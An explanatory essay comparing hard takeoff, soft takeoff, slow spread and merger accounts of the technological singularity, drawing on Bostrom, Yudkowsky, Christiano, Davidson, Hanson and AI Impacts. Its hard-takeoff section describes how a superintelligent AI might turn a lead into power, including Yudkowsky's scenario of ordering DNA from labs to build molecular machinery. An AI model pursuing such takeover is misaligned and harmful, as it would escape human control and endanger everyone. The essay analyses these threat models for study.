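# Hard takeoff, soft takeoff, slow spread or merger: four narratives of the technological singularity and how each would be governed

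## What the singularity is and what the four narratives disagree about

The technological singularity is a supposed future point at which intelligence greater than human begins to drive change faster than people can follow or direct. In most accounts, this intelligence is artificial. Machines would become better than people at designing machines, and progress would then run at the machines' pace. In other accounts, people would become superhuman themselves by joining their minds to computers. Writers who take the idea seriously disagree about how suddenly the change would come and whether anyone could govern it while it happened. Many researchers think it will not come at all.

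### Where the idea comes from

The word "singularity" goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that the two had talked about technical progress speeding up until it seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Von Neumann probably meant ordinary progress, only faster. The idea that machines might overtake people was also around by then. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers".

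The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", a term now used for any feedback loop in which better AI does better AI research, so that progress keeps accelerating. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, however, and people still disagree about whether this undermines the argument. Good was wrong to think it more probable than not that someone would build the machine before 2000, but he was shrewd to expect that it would run on "vast artificial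 neural circuitry".

By 2010 the explosion and the singularity had more or less become synonyms, as Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, noted. The essay that did most to bring them together is by the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described four routes to an intelligence greater than ours:

- computers "wake up" and become superhumanly intelligent;
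- large computer networks, together with their users, wake up as a single superhuman entity;
- the link between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biologists find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

Vinge said he would be surprised if the singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030, a window that is still open. He saw superhuman intellect as its defining feature. Without it, he thought, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed, and progress would eventually stop.

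Vinge also distinguished building an intelligent machine from work on networks and interfaces, which he called "intelligence amplification" and thought would be much easier. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, used that difference to distinguish two kinds of singularity. Both combine accelerating change, a break in history and the arrival of superintelligence. In the singularity of AI, the superintelligence is software, and people may lose control of it or worse. In the singularity of enhanced humans, our descendants merge with their technology and overcome disease and ageing. Eden blames much of the confusion in the debate on people who mix the two up.

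The division is useful, but calling one a nightmare and the other a dream is too simple. Vinge hoped that amplifying human minds would be the safer course, but he could not convince himself that it was. One of his early readers pointed out that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the world was already in the singularity, but he described it as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. This does not meet Eden's three-part definition, because it involves acceleration without a break.

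### Three questions inside "fast or slow"

Superintelligence is an intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and takeoff is the transition to it from roughly human-level AI. People who argue over whether takeoff will be fast or slow often talk past each other, because some may mean how long the transition lasts, others whether it includes sudden jumps, and others whether one project or many lead it.

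The duration of a takeoff also depends on what is being measured. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, points out that takeoff speed is the rate at which AI systems gain intelligence, and does not directly measure how fast the world around them changes. Sarma draws the odd conclusion that a takeoff of hours would disrupt society less than one of years if designers have given the systems the right values, because the more intelligent system would act with more foresight. Assuming the right values is a very large step, but the underlying distinction is sound. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson, a researcher who models AI progress, calls growth in what AI could do a *capabilities takeoff* and growth in its effect on some part of the world an *impact takeoff*. An impact takeoff depends much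 more on bottlenecks and on people's decisions about where to use AI.

How long a takeoff lasts does not determine whether it comes in jumps. The AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, notes that rapid progress can be smooth and predictable, while slow progress can come through surprise breakthroughs. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, compares a smooth takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away but the slope is still dangerously steep.

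A worked example from 2023 shows how a smooth curve can get so steep. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Davidson notes that training a large AI model takes far more computing power than running it. He assumes that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations over four months, which would require chips that can do about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. The model needs about 10¹² operations to produce one token (a word or piece of a word), so once training ends, the same chips can produce about three million tokens a second. That is enough to work on 300,000 tasks at once at ten tokens a second each.

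If each new generation has ten times the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and ten times the training data, training takes a hundred times as much compute and running the model takes ten times as much. The training chips can therefore handle ten times as many tasks in parallel, reaching about 30 million after two generations. Davidson called that model GPT-6, meaning a hypothetical system of that size, not the product OpenAI later sold under the name. If it were as good at AI research as an average OpenAI researcher, the company's research workforce would grow from hundreds to tens of millions, a factor of about 100,000. His best guess was that AI able to overpower humanity could follow in less than a year.

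Progress in this story is continuous. Each model is better than the last by a predictable amount, and weaker models speed up research before the strong one arrives. The doubtful step is from more workers to faster progress, since researchers also need chips for their experiments. Davidson's own odds, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, were more moderate than the example suggests. Even with no discontinuity, he gave about 15% to a takeoff of under a year and about 60% to one of under five years. He measured takeoff from AI that could readily do 20% of economic tasks to AI that could do all of them.

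A project has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead is large enough to dominate all rivals. A short takeoff makes this more likely, because competitors have less time to catch up, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Two laboratories could stay level throughout a very fast takeoff, and one government could monopolise a slow one. Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, uses dominance to classify four possible futures. In one, a single system wins outright. In another, treaties or rivalry prevent that. A third has many interdependent systems that nobody can switch off, and in the last, machines never learn to act without human instructions.

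The vocabulary has added to the confusion. The post *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* complains that people use "slow" for a smooth takeoff that might finish sooner than a "fast" one, and recommends "hard" and "soft" instead. A *hard takeoff* happens too abruptly for institutions to respond while it is underway, and is usually led by one system or project. A *soft takeoff* involves many intermediate systems whose effects are visible before superintelligence arrives, and it can still finish quickly.

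### How to measure a takeoff

The simplest way to compare takeoffs is by how long they take. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified them by the time between human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives his three categories: a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The categories matter for policy because a legislature has time to act during a takeoff that lasts a decade, but not during one that lasts an afternoon. It is hard to say when a takeoff starts and ends. AI is already far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so there may be no particular day on which it reaches human level. Some forecasters have tried to define these points. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), for instance,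 starts from an "Automated Coder", AI that fully automates coding, and ends at AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018 to judge the speed of a takeoff by economic growth instead. He would call a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even that slow takeoff would require average growth of about 19% a year over those four years, whereas at 3% a year output takes about 23 years to double.

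AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applied the general version of this test (a doubling in *n* years with no earlier doubling in 4*n* years) to estimates of world output over the past 12,000 years. It found only two apparent cases of a faster takeoff, both before 3000 BC and one of them around the beginning of agriculture, where the records are sparse. The Industrial Revolution was gradual by this standard.

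However, output can be a misleading measure of takeoff speed. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* separates AI's part of the economy from the rest and observes that AI's part may hardly show in the total until it is about to overtake the rest. In an invented example, AI accounts for 1 unit of output out of 100, and the rest of the economy does not grow. AI's part doubles in the first year, then grows fourfold, eightfold and sixteenfold in the next three. Total output goes from 100 to 101, 107, 163 and then 1,123. Although the AI sector grew explosively from the start, the total grew by only 1% in the first year, about 6% in the second and about 52% in the third, then nearly sevenfold in the fourth, which Christiano's test counts as a fast takeoff.

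A newer yardstick is progress in physical technology. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI improves itself for some months with little visible effect on the physical world, and then produces centuries' worth of technology in months or even days. The slow view also has a feedback loop, but it needs robots and automated factories as well as software, so people see physical signs earlier and the world becomes unrecognisable over a period of years. A third group expects no takeoff, with research going only modestly faster or merely not slowing down.

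Cotra suspects that different estimates of this one number explain most of the remaining disagreement about AI risk. Many people who are relaxed about the danger now expect human-level AI within a few years, just as worried people do, but the two groups differ on what happens next. If a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons, whoever is ahead can probably dictate terms to everyone else, whereas a lead that adds half a percentage point to economic growth is a commercial advantage. A regulator would want an earlier signal than this number, because in Cotra's own fast scenario superhuman AI exists before physical technology has advanced much.

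### The four narratives

The table below compares the main expectations. The durations are rough, and the boundaries between rows are less sharp than they appear.

| Narrative | What happens first | How long it takes | Who or what becomes superhuman | How much time regulators have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard takeoff | AI takes over AI research inside one project | Minutes to months | One system, or the systems of one project | Almost none once it starts; rules must already be in place |
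| Soft takeoff | Many AI systems visibly speed up research and parts of the economy | Perhaps one to ten years, possibly with a very fast finish | Many systems from competing developers | Some years, with less time for each decision as the pace rises |
| Slow spread | Organisations adopt AI one use at a time | Decades | Nothing, in the sense of a runaway superintelligence; AI may still beat people at many tasks | Decades of ordinary lawmaking |
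| Merger | People rely on AI aids, then connect to machines more directly | Decades, with no clear starting point | People joined to machines | Decades in principle, unless machines alone get there first |

In the slow spread narrative, there is no intelligence explosion, so strictly it is an account of why there will be no singularity. It is included as the main rival to the other three. AI can keep improving for a long time, but hospitals, courts and firms take decades to reorganise around it. This differs from the world without a singularity that Vinge imagined, in which hardware stops improving and nothing ever wakes up. The best-known version of the narrative is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's "AI as a normal technology" thesis. *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan* covers a dispute between Cotra and Narayanan over how quickly AI will progress and come into general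 use.

People who expect slow spread therefore disagree with those who expect either kind of takeoff about whether AI that does AI research will keep making the research go faster, and whether the results can reach the rest of the world nearly as quickly. Those who expect a hard takeoff and those who expect a soft one agree about this feedback loop, but disagree about how useful weaker AI systems will be and how easily competitors can copy each other's advances. If weaker systems are already very useful and advances can be copied, the world will be a strange place well before superintelligence. If the crucial gains come late and stay inside one project, the world may look fairly normal until the last few months. The merger narrative depends instead on whether a human brain connected to a computer can contribute enough to be worth keeping in the loop.

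A person living through the early years might not be able to tell which narrative was under way. In both a soft takeoff and a slow spread, AI improves, firms adopt it unevenly and output grows a little faster than before. The difference appears when AI research itself begins to accelerate, which is hard for outsiders to see because most of that research happens inside a handful of companies.

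## The hard takeoff narrative: one system improves past everyone else

The fullest versions of the argument for a hard takeoff come from Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, and Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*. Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He and Bostrom differ in detail, but their shared argument has roughly seven steps:

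1. A project builds an AI that is about as good at AI research as the people who built it.
2. The AI finds improvements that take effect quickly, because they need only new software or rented computers, not new factories.
3. Soon the AI contributes more to its own improvement than the project's staff and the rest of the world together. Bostrom calls this point the *crossover*.
4. The AI gets better at finding improvements at least as fast as the improvements get harder to find.
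5. It therefore reaches superintelligence within days or months.
6. No rival is close enough behind to catch up in that time.
7. The AI, or whoever controls it, turns the intellectual lead into power over the physical world.

The claim that takeoff will be fast depends mostly on steps 3 (an early crossover) and 4 (improvements that do not run out). The claim that a single system wins depends on step 6. Yudkowsky allows that the run-up to superintelligence could take anywhere from seconds to years, and Bostrom thinks a slow takeoff is unlikely but does not rule it out.

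*Superintelligence 6* locates the weakest point just before the crossover. Many exciting projects attract money and talent without ever producing most of what they need for their own progress. Even an extremely useful tool can be nowhere near the crossover. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast.

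### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom reduces the speed of a takeoff to two quantities. *Optimisation power* is the design effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into making a system more intelligent. *Recalcitrance* is how strongly the system resists that effort. The rate of improvement is one divided by the other:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is optimisation power and R is recalcitrance. The relation is true by definition and none of its terms has an agreed unit, so it yields no predictions on its own. It helps distinguish two ways a fast takeoff could happen, through a surge in effort or through the problem becoming easier.

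An invented example shows how growing effort speeds up improvement when recalcitrance stays constant. The project's staff and the outside world together supply 9 units of effort a month, and the system supplies as many units as it has intelligence, starting at 1. Recalcitrance is always 10, meaning that it takes 10 units of effort to raise intelligence by 1. In the first month, total effort is 10 and intelligence rises by 1, to 2. In the second month, total effort is 11 and intelligence rises by 1.1, to 3.1.

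| Months passed | Intelligence if the system's contribution grows | Intelligence if its contribution stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 4 |
| 6 | 8.7 | 7 |
| 12 | 22.4 | 13 |
| 24 | 89.5 | 25 |

The crossover comes in the seventh month, when the system's contribution passes 9. Until then the two columns are fairly close, and an outsider could easily miss the feedback. Total effort grows exponentially throughout, by 10% a month, but whether this is a hard takeoff depends on how long each round of improvement takes. If a round took a day instead of a month, the whole table would cover 24 days. Bostrom thinks the doubling time could be seconds in some scenarios, if the gains come from software.

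Growth is faster if recalcitrance falls, so that each gain makes the next one easier. In Bostrom's example, a system doubles in capability every 18 months while people do nearly all the work. Once the system's own effort matches theirs, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold within 18 months of that point. The formula gives infinite capability at 18 months, so physical limits must intervene before then. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, and the system does all the work, the growing effort and growing difficulty cancel out and progress is linear.

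Yudkowsky illustrates the same issue with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. It dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. Fermi's reactor reached 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. With the same *k* from the immediate, or "prompt", neutrons alone, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

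For AI, Yudkowsky's counterpart of *k* is the return on intellectual work reinvested in improving the intellect. A return below 1 produces a fizzle, in which problems get exponentially harder and even millions of artificial geniuses achieve little more than one. If the return is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the economy as people already do, only faster. An explosion needs a return well above 1 and a short wait between investment and payoff. A gain of 0.1% an hour, reinvested every hour, multiplies the original stake more than 6,000 times in a year, far more than an investment that pays back a hundredfold once a year. A self-improving AI would therefore work on its code long before it built a chip factory. Yudkowsky accepts that improvements to the code eventually run out, but he bets that the AI will by then be clever enough to find something better.

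### Computers and libraries waiting for a better program

Step 2 requires a supply of quick improvements. Bostrom's main candidate is an *overhang*, meaning existing resources that no AI has yet been able to use. If software is the last part to be developed, there may already be enough computers to run vast numbers of copies. A program that needs only one PC could be scaled up thousands of times for a million dollars, and custom chips might multiply that by another ten or a hundred. Written knowledge could be an overhang too. Bostrom imagines a system that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at machine speed. Within a few weeks, it would absorb the Library of Congress and know far more than any person.

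The discussion in *Superintelligence 6* questions why an AI that reads so well would not have already read most of the internet while learning to read. Developers would also have bought a lot of hardware long before that point if hardware helped. Events have favoured this objection, since companies now train language models on much of the public internet in some of the largest data centres ever built, which uses up most of the overhang in both text and hardware before the models reach human level. One participant replied that the ability to use a resource might arrive suddenly, but conceded that the sudden arrival would itself need explaining.

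Part of the hardware overhang remains. When training ends, the chips that trained a model are free to run copies of it, which is how Davidson's GPT-4 example got 300,000 tasks running at once. A better algorithm would also immediately get more out of the same chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a loop in which better software alone keeps progress accelerating while the amount of hardware stays constant. If that is possible, a shortage of chips would not prevent very dangerous capabilities from emerging suddenly. The idea depends heavily on step 4, but no longer on a stock of unused computers.

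Progress might also be steady and only look sudden. Bostrom describes an AI that has a set of specialised tricks and a general reasoner. While the reasoner is worse than the tricks, the AI never uses its answers, so improvements to it are invisible. Once the reasoner overtakes the tricks, the whole system suddenly starts improving at the reasoner's pace. This is a good reason to distrust a flat graph of an AI's performance, but it does not make the underlying research easier.

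### The short distance from apes to humans

Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, yet only humans have been to the moon. If small changes to a brain can make that much difference, further small changes might too. Yudkowsky adds an argument from the fossil record. Evolution works by trial and error, without foresight, yet it did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Later improvements to the brain therefore do not seem to have been drastically harder to find than earlier ones. People could never use the gains from farming or science to speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve its own mind.

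Yudkowsky rightly calls the comparison incredibly oversimplified. Evolutionary pressure on our ancestors to be clever was probably growing, which would partly hide any increase in the difficulty of evolving greater intelligence. There is also a selection effect, because only beings on planets where intelligence evolved can ask how easily it evolves.

The most telling objection comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on the subject in 2008. Hanson suggested that humans pulled ahead of other apes through a one-time gain, the ability to accumulate knowledge as a culture. A language model learns from that knowledge from the start, so it cannot make the same leap. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that AI may not repeat the human leap. It replies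 that AI may be missing some other piece, perhaps long-term memory, and that its abilities could jump once developers supply it. That could happen, but it is a guess, and the comparison with apes is not evidence for it.

The supplement also gives brain size a larger role than Yudkowsky did in 2013. It describes the human brain as a slightly upgraded version of the same hardware, three or four times as large. Yudkowsky had thought that most of the difference lay in the brain's algorithms, and that an *Australopithecus* brain four times the size would not have been a human one. The distinction matters for AI because developers have already made far larger jumps in size. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. It was much more capable, but no takeoff followed. A critical threshold could still lie further on. The comparison with apes makes one plausible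 but doesn't indicate how far away it is, and the supplement acknowledges that nobody knows.

### AlphaGo Zero's three days

In 2017 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind gave a program the rules of Go and no human games to learn from. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the program, AlphaGo Zero, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Given a position, its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search then runs 1,600 simulations of possible continuations for each move and usually finds a better move than the network first suggested. Training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the result of the game. The improved network then guides a stronger search, and the cycle repeats.

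After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. That version had trained for several months. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat it 100 games to 0, using four specialised chips where the older program had used 48.

Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* ("foom" is slang for a hard takeoff), saw two lessons in this. First, centuries of human expertise in Go had turned out to be dispensable, so the need for accumulated knowledge might not hold AI back in other fields either. Second, Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to being far better than all of them in about two years. If ordinary engineering could produce a jump like that without any program rewriting itself, self-improvement might produce a larger one.

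However, the three days covered only one training run, which came after decades of human research. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that programs were already better than human beginners by 1987 and reached the top human level in 2017, at least 30 years later. The same progress took about 49 years in chess, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*. AI Impacts (2020) also gives more than 30 years for draughts and about 20 for StarCraft, though image classification went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in only three. These figures count against a popular picture, which Bostrom borrows from Yudkowsky, in which the village idiot and Einstein are almost level on the scale of possible minds and an AI quickly passes both.

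A defender of the hard takeoff can fairly answer that people did all the research in those decades, so the figures describe the period before the crossover, while the argument is about what happens afterwards. But this answer also weakens AlphaGo Zero as evidence, because people found two of the changes that made it much stronger. Silver and colleagues traced more than 600 points on the Elo rating scale to a newer type of network, and roughly another 600 to merging two networks into one. A lead of 200 points on that scale means winning about three games in four. AlphaGo Zero never changed its own learning method, which a system in a hard takeoff would have to do.

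Go is also unusually well suited to machine learning, because its rules are complete, every finished game has a clear winner, and a practice game takes very few resources. Yudkowsky replies that people had the same complete rules and still needed centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. That is a good reason to think human learning is slow even when information is plentiful, but it doesn't show that AI could shorten a clinical trial or the training run needed to test a new idea for a large AI model.

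### How a head start could become dominance

A rapid takeoff leaves one system in charge only if no other project is taking off at the same time. Bostrom looked at six technology races of the twentieth century, including the atomic bomb, the first satellites and the first human spaceflight, and found that the runner-up was between one and 60 months behind. Gaps of that size are longer than a takeoff of hours or days and much shorter than one of decades. The leader in a fast takeoff would therefore probably finish before anyone else began, while several projects would go through a slow takeoff together.

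The cases in between depend on the shape of the curve. Bostrom imagines a one-year takeoff, with nine months before the crossover and three after, in which the leader is six months ahead of its nearest rival. The two takeoffs overlap, but the leader reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover.

A six-month lead has very different effects under the two growth curves described earlier. When recalcitrance is flat, the ratio between the leader and a rival six months behind on the same curve settles towards a constant, about 1.8 to 1 in the table's example. On Bostrom's curve of falling recalcitrance, the ratio is only about 1.3 to 1 when the leader reaches the crossover. By the time the leader has improved a thousandfold from there, the rival is at just under four times the leader's crossover level, and the ratio is over 250 to 1. Exponential growth alone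 does not turn a modest head start into dominance. Either growth has to be faster than exponential, or the leader has to cross some threshold first and use the time before the rival crosses it.

Rivals can also copy the leader. Bostrom compares a follower to a cyclist sheltering behind the one in front, who loses that shelter by dropping too far back. A rival that falls too far behind may no longer understand the leader's methods, or may lack the systems needed to run them. An AI project might also leak less than a human organisation, because competitors can't poach software as they can disgruntled employees. This assumes that the AI already does most of the work. Until then, the project has ordinary staff who talk and change jobs, and how far ahead developers are is an empirical question.

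Step 7, in which the lead becomes power, is the most speculative part of the classic accounts. In Yudkowsky's 2013 illustration, the AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some of which delivered within 72 hours, and uses the products to build molecular machinery. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since become very good at predicting protein structures, but it is a specialised tool and has not produced any molecular factories. A superintelligence might find a route that nobody has imagined, as Yudkowsky also argues, but it would have to work through laboratories and machines that run at their own speed.

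Even the holder of a real advantage will not necessarily use it to dominate. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who favoured threatening or launching a first strike before the Soviet Union could catch up, but the government did neither. Bostrom attributes such restraint to factors such as the drawbacks of a takeover, uncertainty and the difficulty of coordinating people, which might not hold back a single artificial agent.

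### Why a fast takeoff need not be the worst kind

Yudkowsky thinks a hard takeoff could be good or bad, depending on the AI's goals. Sarma prefers a hard takeoff to a soft one if the system is well designed, because a soft takeoff would leave powerful but still clumsy systems in control of the world for longer. Sarma thinks people imagine a hard takeoff as a violent upheaval partly because the term "intelligence explosion" borrows a metaphor from physics.

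The argument requires that the AI start with the right values and that those values stay stable as it changes itself. Sarma also accepts the usual argument for a soft takeoff, that people may get a chance to step in if the first systems are flawed. A soft takeoff is therefore preferable if the design is wrong. Since nobody can yet check the values of a system much more intelligent than its designers, the chance to correct mistakes seems more important than a smoother transition.

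### MIRI's argument since 2025

MIRI still thinks a sudden takeoff is reasonably likely, but its case no longer depends on one program rewriting itself. *The Problem*, which MIRI put on its website in February 2025, starts by claiming that there is no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. Transistors can switch at least ten million times as fast as neurons can fire. The width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain, but developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips. The paper also lists self-improvement as one of several advantages of software.

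The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that its conclusion does not require recursive self-improvement or unprecedented speed. AI only has to keep getting better at predicting and steering events until it surpasses us. The book argues for acting early because nobody knows where the thresholds are, and waiting until AI is slightly better than people at everything could leave very little time.

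This version is harder to refute than the one from 2013, because gradual progress no longer counts against it. It also loses much of what made the hard takeoff a distinct narrative, since many companies could advance together over several years. The danger would come from the goals of their systems. MIRI is extremely pessimistic about those goals, and its research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively soon.

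The speed of takeoff may affect that estimate more than MIRI allows. A commenter on *The Problem* thought an AI takeover would be about a third as likely if people had three years to work with nearly human-level systems before those systems became obviously superintelligent.

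## The soft takeoff narrative: fast change that builds up across many systems

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) gives the best-known argument for expecting a soft takeoff, and with it some years of working with nearly human-level AI. Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world, bringing growth almost as fast and military power almost as great.

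The argument relies on competition. Christiano reasons that if a project can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worth raising half as much to train an AI that merely transformed the world, and making huge profits for six months. The same reasoning applies to weapons, since a rival could have spent less money earlier on a smaller military advantage and used it to seize the leader's project before it was finished.

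According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### A slow takeoff, year by year

The table below shows a hypothetical path that passes Christiano's test, in which a four-year doubling of world output must come before the first one-year doubling. Output is 100 at the start of 2027 and grows 3% that year. Each later year's growth rate is 1.5 times the previous year's.

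| Year | Growth | Output at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 103 |
| 2028 | 4.5% | 108 |
| 2029 | 7% | 115 |
| 2030 | 10% | 127 |
| 2031 | 15% | 146 |
| 2032 | 23% | 179 |
| 2033 | 34% | 240 |
| 2034 | 51% | 363 |
| 2035 | 77% | 642 |
| 2036 | 115% | 1,383 |

Output doubles over the four years from 2030 to 2033, so this is a slow takeoff. In 2036 alone, it more than doubles. By the end of that year, the economy is nearly 14 times as large as it was ten years earlier, and more than half of the increase has come in 2036. A government that became alarmed at 10% growth in 2030 would have about five years to prepare for that final year. A government that waited for the four-year doubling to finish would have two years. If growth had instead stayed at 3% until the end of 2035 and then jumped to 115%, the takeoff would count as fast under the test, although the final year's growth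 would be the same.

Davidson's model follows a similar pattern. His central prediction, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, is that AI will take about three years to go from 20% to 100% of jobs and will become significantly superhuman within another year.

### Hanson's economy of small inventions

Hanson had reached a similar conclusion by a different route. He and Yudkowsky debated the subject in a long series of blog posts in late 2008 and in person in 2011. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", and by "fast" he meant weeks or hours, according to a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which gears led to steam engines, steam engines led to railways, and the world changed over some decades, with no particular moment when industrialisation happened.

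The disagreement was as much about whether the takeoff would be local as about whether it would be fast. If progress consists of many small inventions that people trade, no single project can easily outgrow the rest. If 100 equally inventive AI firms each make one improvement a month, a firm that trades with all the others benefits from 100 improvements a month, while a firm that cuts itself off gets one. To pull ahead alone, it would have to be more inventive than all the others combined.

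A cleverer firm would keep buying from the others but stop selling to them. It would lose the income from sales, which its rivals can reinvest, so in the long run it should fall behind. But that may not happen soon enough to stop a runaway project. AI companies have survived for years on investors' money, and a government could fund a secret project by taxing the rest of the growing economy. A firm can also sell the use of an invention without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Trade therefore makes a runaway project less likely, but doesn't rule one out.

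Hanson's more specific expectations have held up poorly. He thought the first human-level AIs would be copies of human brains, and he expected separate systems for separate fields. Yudkowsky counts language models against him on the second point, because a single model is good at many different tasks. That is a fair point about generality but not about locality, since several companies have built about equally general models.

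A newer version of Hanson's argument does not depend on copying brains. The 2025 podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, with the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, criticizes the term "intelligence explosion" as being like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities. If more intelligence likewise needs changes across the whole economy before it yields benefits, a single laboratory can't supply them all.

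Brian Tomasik, writing on the website Reducing Suffering, thinks it reasonable to ask whether narrow AI becomes general at some fairly crisp point, though he doubts that many serious thinkers believe a machine will one day "wake up". If there is no crisp point, each partly general system is useful in its own right and the takeoff is softer. Tomasik describes the piece as a "random dump of some ideas", and it raises the question without settling it.

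### How often technologies jump

If steady progress is normal for technology, that is some reason to expect it from AI. The research group AI Impacts set out to count the exceptions in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). Its researchers collected inventions that had a reputation for suddenness and found historical data on a relevant measure, such as the weight of cotton that one person could clean in a day. They then calculated how many years ahead of the earlier trend each advance came. For example, if a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year, and five years later an invention takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in five, or a discontinuity of 95 years. The researchers called a jump "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to stand out.

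They examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of more than ten years, including 39 of more than a century. Only 14 of those 39 were robust, and ten events produced them. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes all ten:

- the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt;
- the steamship *Great Eastern*;
- the first and second working telegraph cables across the Atlantic;
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight;
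- the George Washington Bridge in New York;
- the Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War;
- the first intercontinental missile;
- nuclear weapons;
- a superconductor that worked at a much higher temperature than earlier ones.

About a third of the trends had at least one robust jump of a century or more. The researchers looked for sudden cases, so the share for technology in general is probably lower. Neither of the two AI trends, chess and image recognition, had a jump of even ten years. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no convincing argument that AI is more prone to large jumps than other technologies. But Grace came to think that jumps were more common than she had assumed.

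The pattern of the jumps supports Christiano's view. Most of them were in features that are nice to have but aren't the main purpose of the product. Sixteen such features, including ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other trends. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, but Grace found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. Sudden jumps seem to be rarer in the features buyers care about most, and AI companies are competing hard to make their products useful.

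The history of transatlantic flight supports Yudkowsky's view. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record for an ocean liner in 1909, but it could not cross an ocean. Planes then became faster while their range increased gradually towards the 1,600 or so miles needed to cross the Atlantic. When two British airmen made the crossing in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Steady improvement in speed and range had produced a sudden drop in the crossing time. AI might have a similar threshold if, say, it cannot run a research project until it can work reliably for weeks. Such jumps are not always a surprise, however. Grace thinks anyone who had followed the progress of rockets could have predicted the jump that missiles made in 1957.

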